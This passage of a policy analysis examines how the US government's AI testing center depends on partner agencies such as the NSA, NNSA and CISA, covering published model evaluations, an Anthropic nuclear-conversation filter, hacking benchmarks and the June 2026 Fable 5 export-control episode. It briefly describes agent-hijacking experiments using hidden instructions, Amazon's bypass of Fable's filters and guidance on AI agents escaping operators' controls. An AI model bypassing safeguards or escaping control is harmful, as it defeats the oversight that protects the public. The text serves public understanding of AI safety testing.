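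The two camps have produced work since then, sometimes together. In October the center, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that escape their operators' controls during training or testing, and the center developed the document with the NSA's AI security office, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On December 2 the cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA published a statement on what frontier models can do to encryption, which The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) summarized. The agencies found no immediate and widespread threat, but did not name the systems that AI companies' recent discoveries affect. NIST, which writes the federal government's encryption standards, did not co-publish the statement.

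## What the partners supplied, domain by domain

The argument about who should test AI models depends partly on whether partner agencies lend the center what it asks for, as supporters assume, or too little, as critics suspect. There is little public evidence for either view. NIST credited four partner agencies in an evaluation it published in December 2024, a month after the taskforce began, and has listed no partners with the model assessments it has published since. The only classified testing program anyone has described in detail, the NNSA's work on Anthropic's Claude models, began before the taskforce existed.

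### The published evaluations

The best-documented tests that the center has run or joined are these:

| Evaluation | Date | Domains | Who ran it | Partner agency named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot exercise with other countries' institutes | October–November 2024 | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual ability | The center and foreign institutes | None listed |
| Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Published November 19, 2024 | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | The center and the UK AI Safety Institute | None |
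| OpenAI's o1 | Published December 18, 2024 | Cyber, biology, software and AI development | The center and the UK AI Safety Institute | NSA, CISA, NIH, Homeland Security |
| Experiments on hijacking AI agents | Published January 2025 | Agent security | The center | None listed |
| Two reports on DeepSeek's models | By March 2026 | General assessment; political narratives | The center | None listed |
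| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | After June 16, 2026 | Not specified in NIST's listing | The center | None listed |

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* attributes the testing to the center's own staff and those of its British counterpart, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The center published it the day before announcing the taskforce, so it is not surprising that no partner agency is credited.

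The o1 evaluation came four weeks later. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the NSA and CISA assisted with the cyber tests, and experts from NIH and Homeland Security assisted with the biology tests. The paper does not mention the Department of Energy, which had brought ten laboratories into the taskforce. This may be because the evaluation had no nuclear tests, though several of those laboratories also employ biologists.

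Even the published scores require careful interpretation. NIST's summary gives o1 36 percent on one set of the British institute's hacking challenges, against 46 percent for the best comparison model. The technical report on the same evaluation (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) gives both models 46 percent. The version of o1 tested also had trouble using software tools, and staff had to build workarounds before they could measure much else.

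The other tests in the table provide little evidence about borrowing because they didn't need weapons experts. The pilot exercise used three public benchmarks, and the institutes suspected that models had already nearly mastered two of them. NIST explained that the institutes went ahead to learn how to run a test jointly. The January 2025 experiments measured how easily an attacker could take over an AI agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads.

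The center also didn't need permission to test the Chinese models, because their developers had already released the weights. In its March 2026 slides, NIST listed the two DeepSeek reports under "rapid-fire" evaluation of Chinese systems. One report examined the models' tendency to repeat Communist Party narratives, a subject about which Los Alamos has no special knowledge.

The GLM-5.2 assessment matters mainly for its timing. Z.ai released the model on June 16, after White House officials had told the center to stop publishing model assessments, yet NIST lists the assessment on the center's public page. Either the halt did not apply to Chinese models or officials had relaxed it. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

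### What "more than 40" counts

In May 2026, NIST announced that the center had completed more than 40 "such evaluations", about ten times the number of model evaluations in the preceding table. NIST did not define an evaluation, which helps explain the gap. The previous sentence of the announcement covered tests of unreleased models, assessments of released ones and "other research".

The number of evaluations depends as much on the unit counted as on the definition of an evaluation. The center tested o1 in three domains and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four, so its tests of those two models could count as two evaluations or seven. A developer might also send several versions of a model in the weeks before a release, and the center could count each one.

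Most of the 40 evaluations were probably lighter than the classified cyber tests that the Federation of American Scientists estimated would take about two staff-years each. At that rate, 40 evaluations would take 80 staff-years. The center signed its first developer agreements in August 2024, 21 months before the announcement. If it had about 30 people, all working on nothing else, they would have supplied about 50 staff-years in that time. The figure of 30 is a guess based on the British institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and over three times the center's workforce. Most of the 40 could have been automated runs of existing question sets, which a small team can repeat on each new model with little extra work.

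At least some of the unpublished work certainly took place, because OpenAI and Anthropic described the center's attacks on their products in 2025. Neither account shows how often a partner agency helped.

### Nuclear and radiological

On the public evidence, the NNSA has supplied more for AI testing than any other partner agency, and it supplied this help to Anthropic. In November 2024, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency's staff had been attacking Claude 3 Sonnet since April to learn whether someone could use it to help develop a nuclear weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. The pilot was to run through February 2025 so that the NNSA could also test the model's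 successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The center could not have founded the program. In April 2024 it had no agreement with Anthropic, and it did not reach one until August. Commerce and Energy had not yet signed their memorandum on sharing resources, and the taskforce was not formed until seven months later.

It is harder to establish whether the center joined later. Axios mentioned the center only to note its separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Wendin Smith, the NNSA's associate administrator for counterterrorism, told Axios that her agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for this kind of test, and did not mention a partnership with Commerce. Anthropic's August 2025 account of the results also did not mention the center. By then, Commerce was supposed to negotiate with AI companies for both departments, but the NNSA and Anthropic seem to have kept their own arrangement.

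NIST's March 2026 slides also support this. They list cyber, chemical and biological capabilities as the subjects of the center's national security evaluations, but not nuclear ones. The nuclear work most likely ran directly between the NNSA and the company. Energy may have briefed someone at the center on its conclusions, as the memorandum allowed, but neither has mentioned it.

The best-known product is the filter for nuclear conversations that Anthropic built from the NNSA's list of warning signs. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) dates its announcement to August 21, 2025, by which time Anthropic was running it on a limited share of Claude's traffic. To refine the filter, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations, some worrying and some innocent, using examples from the NNSA. It ran them through the filter and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked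 them against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the filter and repeated the cycle.

The filter detected 94.8 percent of weapons queries with no false alarms, but that result is weaker than it looks because the test included few harmless conversations. Together with the 96.2 percent overall accuracy Anthropic reported, these figures imply that about 73 percent of the test conversations were weapons queries. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. If there were 300, about 80 were harmless, which is too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate of almost 4 percent.

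In ordinary traffic, where almost nobody is trying to build a bomb, even a much lower false-alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real catches. Anthropic corrected its false alarms over Middle East news with a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The filter also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running, but they were sending deliberately alarming prompts, so this is modest evidence of how it would perform against a careful adversary.

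Anthropic planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters "in partnership with NNSA". Anthropic's blueprint has no role for the center. Nobody has published what the NNSA found when it attacked the models, or who paid for a year of its staff's time.

### Chemical and biological

NIST's only public evidence that it borrowed biological expertise is half a sentence in the o1 evaluation crediting NIH and Homeland Security. They assisted with an unclassified test that used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained in their report on the earlier Claude test that models already answered textbook questions about as well as experts, so a slightly higher score on those revealed little about risk. LAB-Bench questions involve tasks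 such as reading a table in a research paper or working out the effect of a change to a DNA sequence, and its creators had recorded how PhD-level biologists scored.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well below the biologists in every category the center tried except tables. The center then gave it bioinformatics software, and it outscored them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Similarly, o1 performed about as well as other models without tools and better with them. Testing without the software would have underestimated both models.

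Specialists from NIH could have judged whether the questions resembled real laboratory work, and Homeland Security could have pointed out which skills an attacker would lack. It is not public whether they did either. The technical report on o1 has a section on what the NSA and CISA contributed to the cyber tests, but no similar section for biology. The British institute also tested biology but chose not to publish its findings.

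Neither 2024 evaluation covered chemistry. NIST's March 2026 slides list it among the subjects the center assesses but give no results. The national laboratories' contribution is equally hard to find. When PNNL joined the taskforce in December 2024, Jessica Baweja, one of its representatives, said the group would let AI safety experts evaluate models before release, but the laboratory announced no test. The nuclear filter is the only finished product that anyone has credited to the national laboratories.

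In a 2024 memorandum, Biden ordered a roadmap and pilot project for classified chemical and biological tests that would have filled this gap, but no agency has publicly reported completing either. Trump did not rescind the memorandum until more than a year after the roadmap was due. The roadmap may well be classified, so the lack of a public report is only weak evidence that it was never finished. The taskforce's first goal in March 2026 was still to "operationalize" the collaboration, which is slightly stronger evidence.

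Private organizations have made more contributions that outsiders can see, and the center can share improved versions of the benchmarks they lend it. Scale AI, the data company behind the DualChem chemistry questions, announced its partnership with the center in February 2025. The partnership took 20 months to produce its first benchmark.

DualChem tests how much a beginner could gain from a model's answers about chemistry and where the model's safeguards fall short. Most earlier chemistry benchmarks ask for plainly harmful help, which a well-trained model refuses. Scale's researchers instead wrote realistic questions whose answers could serve a good purpose or a bad one. They expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. FedScoop reported that they found no such relationship, and that models usually answered even after recognizing that a question could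 have harmful uses. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale and worked alongside the center, said this surprised her most.

That finding about safeguards is useful, and researchers didn't need a security clearance to get it. But a contractor can't put classified facts into questions that uncleared staff write and run. The benchmark also measures only the quality of answers. To measure how much those answers help a beginner, researchers would have to compare people who had the model with people who didn't.

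### Cyber

The center's published hacking tests used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers took from four professional-level capture-the-flag competitions. The fastest human teams solved some in under ten minutes and took many hours on others. For each challenge, the center put the model in an isolated Linux system with standard security tools and gave it up to 100 messages, each with at most one command. It ran every challenge ten times.

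| Model | Solved at least once in ten attempts | Average over single attempts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 45% (18 of 40) | 35% |
| Best comparison model for o1 | 35% (14 of 40) | 30% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5 percent) a month before. With so few challenges, the standard error on o1's 45 percent is about 8 points, so its lead over the best comparison model could easily be luck. The lead is a bit more convincing because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had. It was also fairly consistent, succeeding in about 78 percent of attempts on the 18 challenges it solved at least once.

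The center could do all of that without another agency. Afterwards, specialists from the NSA, CISA and the center read transcripts of what o1 and the comparison models had done. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the challenges were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses implied for real attacks.

The NSA analyst's review of Cybench transcripts is the clearest public example of the taskforce working as its founders described. This kind of help was also about the easiest to give. Cybench is public, so the analyst could read the transcripts without a secure room. The analyst's experience may come from classified operations, but an analyst can often say "a real network would have caught that" without revealing why. The review gave the center a sense it had lacked of whether a contest puzzle resembles a real target, without the NSA giving up its secrets.

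The analysts did not supply the challenges, however. All 40 of the center's were public, while the British institute used 47, of which 32 were privately developed. Given its knowledge, the NSA would help more by writing a few private challenges than by commenting on public ones. If it has written any for the center, neither agency has disclosed them. Their October 2026 guidance on containing runaway AI agents shows that the two were still working together, though on advice rather than tests.

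The NSA's own testing is much larger and has a different purpose, as its work with Mythos against foreign networks shows. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an unnamed, recently departed senior official as saying that shutting that work down would have been "unilateral disarmament". It also reported that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had spent billions on AI, partly on weapons that need less human control and partly on checking whether hostile AI systems could penetrate military networks or crack nuclear codes.

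Those billions are spread across several agencies and include spending on weapons, so they are not a budget for evaluating commercial models. Much of the testing uses AI to examine the government's own defenses. That could teach the NSA a good deal about what a model can do, but nothing in the report suggests that the center received the money or the results.

In 2026, even the NSA was short of computing power, one of the five inputs. Classified networks did not have enough advanced chips to run frontier models, according to The Next Web, and spy agencies had been unable to fully install or test the newest ones. That left the NSA with little spare capacity to lend. The White House approved the $9 billion chip request to relieve the shortage.

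### The December cryptography statement

o1's three extra puzzles in 2024 were textbook cryptography with a planted weakness. Two years later, AI companies were finding weaknesses that nobody had planted. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had identified a new theoretical method for attacking mathematical problems that encryption relies on. It said nobody could use the method in a practical attack at present. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that the method would need a quantum computer, and could work even against some "post-quantum" encryption, the kind designed to resist such machines.

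The government responded on December 2 with two documents. In an advisory to agencies that run national security systems, the NSA called the discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". It told the agencies to move to post-quantum encryption and to isolate and monitor any system they could not fix immediately. In a calmer joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The two assessments are compatible because foreign intelligence services already store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so a method that is useless today can still endanger secrets that must be kept for decades.

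The Paypers reported that the agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies involved. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and could not yet give details, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others backed the US call to upgrade encryption systems.

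The episode is good evidence that security agencies can quickly assess a frightening AI result and agree on public advice with the companies that found it, but it offers little evidence about testing. The discoveries came from the companies' own research and disclosures. The agencies judged the consequences but did not report evaluating a model. NIST contributed the post-quantum standards that everyone was told to adopt, which is the kind of work it did before it had an AI center. The center could have advised on whether the models that made the discoveries might make more, but it was not a signatory.

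### Why silence proves little

The record doesn't show whether the taskforce stopped after doing one useful thing in December 2024 or went on to do a good deal of work in secret.

The NNSA's program shows how easily a classified test can stay secret. It had been running for seven months before the public learned of it, and only because Anthropic told a reporter. Without that disclosure, the public record on nuclear testing would have been as empty as the one on chemical testing. Similarly, outsiders know that the British institute ran biology tests only because it announced that it was withholding the findings. The center's agreements with developers also provide for confidential sharing of results, which keeps even unclassified findings from the public.

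Journalists have since described work that the center had not announced. Transformer reported that Chris Fall, then the center's director, received a briefing on the capabilities of the Anthropic models that Commerce blocked in June 2026, and that he later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. According to Hindustan Times, the center was still coordinating with other agencies in June.

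How much a lack of public evidence should count against a classified test depends on how likely the test was to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the center and the NSA ran a joint classified test in 2025. If nine out of ten such tests would leave no public trace, finding no trace should lower the estimate only to about 47 percent.

NIST's silence about unclassified help is a little more informative, because it could name its partners freely, as it did with four agencies in December 2024. But it has had few occasions to give credit since then. The model assessments on its later lists are all of Chinese systems, where it had less reason to call in the NSA or NIH, and officials stopped it from publishing on American ones. If the taskforce had done very little, secrecy would hide that too, and its members have no incentive to correct a generous impression.

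### The five inputs, domain by domain

In the table below, "documented" means that a named agency, official or company has described someone supplying that input for a particular test. "Announced only" means there is only a promise or a general description, and "unknown" means there is none of these. The nuclear domain has one row for the NNSA's tests with Anthropic and another for the center's own role.

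| Tests | Expert knowledge | Cleared people | Approved facilities and computers | Access to the model | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, NNSA with Anthropic | Documented | Documented | Documented | Documented | Unknown |
| Nuclear, through the center | Announced only | Unknown | Announced only | Announced only | Unknown |
| Chemical, through the center | Announced only | Unknown | Announced only | Announced only | Unknown |
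| Biological, through the center | Documented | Unknown | Announced only | Documented | Unknown |
| Cyber, through the center | Documented | Unknown | Announced only | Documented | Unknown |

Some of these markings are judgment calls. Anthropic and the NNSA did not discuss their testers' clearances, but people who work in a top-secret environment need them. The NSA analysts who read o1's transcripts almost certainly held clearances too, though the test did not require them. Most of the "announced only" entries under facilities are based on the taskforce's founding announcement, which promised "technical infrastructure." The nuclear and chemical "announced only" entries under model access are based on the May 2026 agreements with developers, which support testing in classified environments.

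OpenAI and Anthropic provided the documented model access for biology and cyber through their agreements with the center, not through a partner agency. Both documented cases of partners lending the center expertise come from the o1 evaluation. The table omits the NSA's own work with Mythos because accounts of it rest mainly on unnamed officials. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, confirmed only that the agency was talking to developers about the White House's voluntary testing program, according to ExecutiveGov.

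## Whether the center can count on help it does not control

Partner agencies are publicly known to have helped the center with one evaluation, the December 2024 test of OpenAI's o1. Nobody has said publicly how long that help took to arrange or whether any agency has since refused a request. The center's design assumes that agencies will lend expertise whenever it asks, so its work depends heavily on what it can do when an agency refuses or, more likely, delays.

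### What the chair can do about a refusal

The center's director reports to the director of NIST, who reports to the commerce secretary. The NSA's director answers to the secretary of war, the NNSA's administrator to the energy secretary, and CISA's director to the secretary of homeland security. Only the president has authority over all of them. If a weapons laboratory refuses to lend a physicist, the center's director can appeal through the head of NIST to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who can ask the energy secretary to intervene. The energy secretary may well side with his own laboratory, and hardly anyone would start that process over a week of one physicist's time.

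No statute requires agencies to lend the center their expertise or developers to submit their models. Biden's memorandum told agencies to run tests and share the results with the center, but Trump rescinded it in June 2026. According to NIST's careers page, the 2025 AI Action Plan gave the center seventeen tasks, including coordination between agencies. The plan did not give the center any power over those agencies.

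So the center has to make lending worthwhile, mainly by offering early access to models. That was a fair trade in December 2024, when the NSA's analysts read some transcripts and got a close look at how an unreleased model went about hacking. Early access is worth less now, because an agency that can get a model from its developer doesn't need the center for it. The NSA tested Mythos through Anthropic's own program, and since June the security agencies have had instructions to form their own partnerships with AI companies.

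Lending is therefore probably most reliable when the lending agency also wants the results. A busy manager can easily refuse to lend a laboratory chemist to grade a benchmark that only the center will use.

### Too little money to pay for help

The center could buy some of what it borrows if it had the money, but its regular appropriation is $10 million a year. At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 a year for a technical employee, that would pay for about 28 people if the center spent nothing on computers.

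If the center ordered classified evaluations from a national laboratory at two staff-years each, and the cost per person were the same, each evaluation would cost about $700,000. Ten a year would cost $7 million, leaving $3 million of the appropriation for everything else, so the center has to ask for free help.

Other parts of Commerce have far more money. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. The increase alone would be almost eighteen times the center's appropriation.

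NIST's careers page, updated on September 30, 2026, lists six teams at the center, none of which was hiring. The center may have filled its posts, or it may have been waiting for Congress to fund the 34 new posts in its budget request for the fiscal year that began the next day. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported departures but gave no number.

### Three heads in four months

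The center had lost its leaders before. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025, when the institute's staff feared layoffs, neither it nor NIST had a permanent head. Laurie Locascio had left NIST at the start of the year, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, had just announced her departure.

Turnover was faster in 2026. In April Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, and he was out within days. Accounts of why differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a Commerce official who said the department had decided to go in another direction, and other sources who said Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when it picked Chris Fall instead. According to MeriTalk's summary of a Washington Post report, Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for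 Anthropic. Transformer also reported that the White House stepped in, four days into his tenure.

The difference matters to a partner agency. If Commerce changed its mind, the commerce secretary chooses the taskforce's chair. If the Post is right, the White House can veto the choice, and a director who wants to keep the job has to consider more than the quality of the tests.

Fall left in July. A Commerce spokesperson told CyberScoop that Arvind Raman, NIST's director, would also be the center's acting director, and gave no reason for Fall's departure. Raman still held both jobs in November. Agencies working with the center therefore dealt with three different heads between April and July.

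Turnover at the top need not stop the borrowing, because specialists arrange much of it among themselves and may stay longer than their directors. Transformer's sources said in July that testing was continuing as before, and the staff still included Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But signing a reimbursable agreement or pressing another agency for a physicist requires a director whom other agencies expect to be there next year.

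### Who was consulted about Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the government had about a day to decide whether a commercial AI model was too dangerous to leave on sale, which is the kind of decision the center exists to inform.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on June 9. Fable, the public version, had filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos had fewer filters and went only to selected partners. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it, the US government, Britain's institute and private testers had spent a combined thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had also told the government about the release date several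 times and nobody had objected.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's filters. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026), the White House then asked the NSA to help review the finding, and the NSA replied that someone could remove the safeguards. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday.

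The order was an export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a license. The letter, signed by Lutnick, barred Anthropic from giving any foreign person access without a license, including its own foreign employees. The center has no power to issue such a letter.

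The sources disagree about what drove the decision and where the center came in:

| Account | What drove the decision | The center's part |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | A contest among people close to the president | Seems to have tested the model days before, with little influence |
| WIRED | The NSA's finding that the bypass worked | Its researchers joined the talks with Anthropic afterwards |
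| Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, in S&P Global | "Our evaluation of the risks" | The place in Commerce where such assessments are done |

Kessler's testimony to a House committee in July seems to contradict the other two accounts. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the letter. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the center. But S&P Global does not quote him as saying that the center had examined Amazon's finding or recommended the controls. He was also defending an unprecedented order to a skeptical committee, and had good reason to give it a technical basis. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief, drawing on Politico, supports WIRED's version. It reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent cited the NSA's review as "proof" while they argued with Anthropic's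 chief executive that Friday.

Other motives may have played a part. According to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the bypass. Anthropic disputed this, saying the White House had never raised it. The center's tests could not have settled whether the group had used the bypass, which is a matter for intelligence agencies.

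The most plausible reading is that the center had tested the model, the White House relied on the NSA for the urgent question, and Kessler later described the normal division of labor as if it had applied in this case. A dated report from the center on Amazon's method would change that assessment.

The center was more visible in the negotiations to lift the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, and that the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary, and the center has not published its own. It doesn't contradict the NSA, because a filter can stop nearly every attack and still miss one narrow method. The officials' main problem was therefore to judge how much that method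 helped an attacker.

Anthropic tried to answer this by giving the same task to other models. It found that eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the attack code that Amazon had obtained from Fable. Making such comparisons is a measurement agency's job, but the public version comes from the company that had the most to gain from the result.

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30. The center's findings may have helped, although Transformer credits Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with pressing Commerce to reopen access. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the department's right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Those commitments included giving "designated government partners" early access, along with staff and computing power to help them test. The threat of export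 controls may therefore secure access to models better than the center's voluntary agreements can, but the government has not said that the center will be one of those partners.

In this episode, the NSA gave the White House an opinion in less than a day, so slow procedures do not always prevent a partner from helping. Nothing public shows the center getting an answer from the NSA that quickly.

### Closer to the White House

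In the autumn the administration began to bring the center closer to the people who can get such answers. The three senior officials due to move to the White House would answer to Cairncross and to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to the October report that CNA relayed. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which it did not name. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The two reports may describe the same change. Formally, the center still reports to NIST's director.

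Trump had meanwhile set up a separate body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy, and on October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. The Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other known members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None is from Commerce. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, so the report would be due around the start of February 2027.

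Critics of the new reporting line told the AP that the White House could politicize the center's decisions, and that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that putting Clayton and a Pentagon official on the Force framed model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. Events in 2026 support the worry. The White House had reportedly removed one director already, and Senator Budd's office wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios to ask who had stopped the center from publishing. Companies also have reason to care, because they gave the center their models partly for its neutrality as a technical office.

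Others told the AP that being close to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It could also help the center borrow expertise, because a request from the White House reaches the head of an agency, while one from a small office at NIST reaches someone who has to ask permission. The June episode is a fair example. But White House staff would then decide which requests to make, and they might have little interest in routine work, such as checking whether last year's chemistry questions are still hard enough. Moving three senior people out of a center of perhaps 30 would also take away a tenth of its staff, and probably those who know the partners best.

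The arrangement became unstable within weeks, when Cairncross lost his job in November. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton also became acting national cyber director until the Senate votes on Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. If the October plan went ahead and Clayton took over Cairncross's share of it, some of the center's senior staff now answer to the director of national intelligence.

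That would give them a superior with real influence over the NSA, one of the intelligence agencies Clayton coordinates. The arrangement would also be close to the evaluation center that Cairncross proposed in the spring. Clayton may or may not use his influence to help the center. A White House official told MeriTalk which offices Clayton had worked with closely as head of the Force, including the NSA, Treasury and the Pentagon's research officials. The official did not mention Commerce, but may not have meant the list to be complete.

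### Cuts at the agencies that lend

Even agencies that want to help the center need staff to spare. The clearest warning concerns CISA, whose specialists helped review o1's hacking attempts. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that in November senators questioned Michael LoSapio, Trump's choice to run the agency, about proposed cuts to its budget and staff. It also describes outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies that followed rushed repairs of software flaws AI had found. CISA has duties under the June executive order as well. Its analysts now have more urgent work than reading transcripts for the center.

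No public account ties a late or canceled AI test to cuts at CISA or any other partner, and proposed cuts may not take effect. The risk comes from the terms on which agencies lend their help. The 2024 agreement requires only the Energy Department's best effort, so if its laboratories lost staff, it could lend the center less without breaking the agreement. Outsiders couldn't tell, because they don't know how much it was lending before.

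### What reliable lending would look like

Some evidence that could settle whether the center can count on outside help would reveal no secrets. One example would be a reimbursable agreement under which the center orders a stated number of evaluations from a laboratory. NIST could publish that number in its yearly budget submission and keep the questions classified.

Disclosing staff loans would be just as informative. PNNL named its two representatives to the taskforce in 2024, and NIST could go further by listing how many people other agencies had sent to work at the center, which agencies they came from and how long they stayed. The NSA would probably not allow names, but a count would be enough. Reporting four specialists on one-year assignments, for example, would be far more informative than reporting "participants" from more than 10 agencies.

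Turnaround times matter because of the June order's 30-day limit. Suppose a classified test needs a question writer, a grader, time on an accredited computer and a classification review, all from other agencies, and each arrives on time 80 percent of the time. If the delays are independent, all four arrive on time in only about 41 percent of tests (0.8⁴). For all four to arrive on time in 90 percent of tests, each would have to be on time about 97 percent of the time. Average turnaround would not show this problem, so the useful figure is the share of whole tests finished within 30 days.

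The center would also have to count the requests that agencies turned down. Twenty loans would be a good record if it had asked for 25 and a poor one if it had asked for 200. GAO, which audits classified programs for Congress, could collect these figures without publishing the details of any test. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, could ask GAO to do this.

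## Whether secret results can be put to use

A partner agency's classified test results may change nothing, even if they arrive on time. Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model can break into a type of pump controller that many water utilities use. The developer could retrain the model or block such requests, CISA could warn the utilities, Congress could pay for repairs, and the public could decide how far to trust the product. Each needs a different part of the finding and faces a different obstacle to getting it.

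### What the developer may learn

Under Executive Order 14409, the departments that build the benchmark are to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The order does not define "appropriate" or set a deadline for telling anyone, and Breaking Defense concluded that developers "may or may not be informed". The order is also unclear about who decides. The sentence after the sharing requirement gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, and Budd (2026), the Republican senator who defended the center that June, took this to include deciding when to share results. Whoever decides, a developer can't sue for its score, because the order creates no right enforceable against the government.

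A company that joins the voluntary framework should at least learn whether its model gets the label, since the framework exists partly to determine this. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also expected participating companies to learn their scores, but thought developers without clearances might not.

Engineers need more than a score to fix a model. If the NSA tells the company only that its model is "covered", the company can delay the release or limit who gets it, but its engineers won't know what to fix. If the NSA names the category, such as industrial controllers, the company can train the model to refuse questions about them, but this will also frustrate engineers who have legitimate questions. A transcript of the successful attack would let the company fix that weakness, but it contains the test question and the technique, so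 it is probably what the agency is least likely to release.

Giving security clearances to some company staff solves part of the problem. A cleared engineer in an accredited room could read the transcript, point out a grading mistake and tell the testers which details she needs. She could not copy the attack into training data on the company's ordinary servers, or explain it to the uncleared colleagues who would do most of the repair. Anthropic could use the NNSA's list of nuclear warning signs because the agency wrote it at a classification level the company could handle.

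### Other agencies and Congress

Trump rescinded Biden's order that agencies share evaluation results with the center, but the general rules on classified information still allow sharing. Under Executive Order 13526, an agency that receives classified information can normally pass it to officials at other agencies who have a clearance and a need-to-know, unless the agency that produced it has marked it as needing that agency's approval. Intelligence agencies use such markings to protect their sources, so the center might be allowed to read an NSA finding but not to forward it to the Department of Energy without the NSA's approval.

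Many of the people who could act on a finding work outside government. The June order directs CISA to help get security tools to "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", where few staff hold clearances. Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, noted that even many cybersecurity professionals at large infrastructure companies will not know what the tests found. Intelligence agencies have long handled this problem with tearline reports, which follow the secret version with one that more people may read. In the pump example, CISA could tell utilities to disconnect the controller from the internet without revealing how the flaw was found.

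Members of Congress can see classified information by virtue of their office, though their aides need clearances. But members have trouble finding out what to ask for. Hickok objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives GAO no role. The missing summary matters more, since GAO can audit a program without an executive order, although intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits.

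Committee boundaries also make secret results harder to use. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, while the House Science Committee oversees NIST and approved the bill to make the center permanent. The lawmakers deciding what the center needs may therefore know the least about the classified tests it takes part in.

### The June 2026 halt

Until June 2026, the center published some information about its unclassified tests. On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the center to stop issuing its model assessments. The article relied on unnamed sources, and no written instruction is public.

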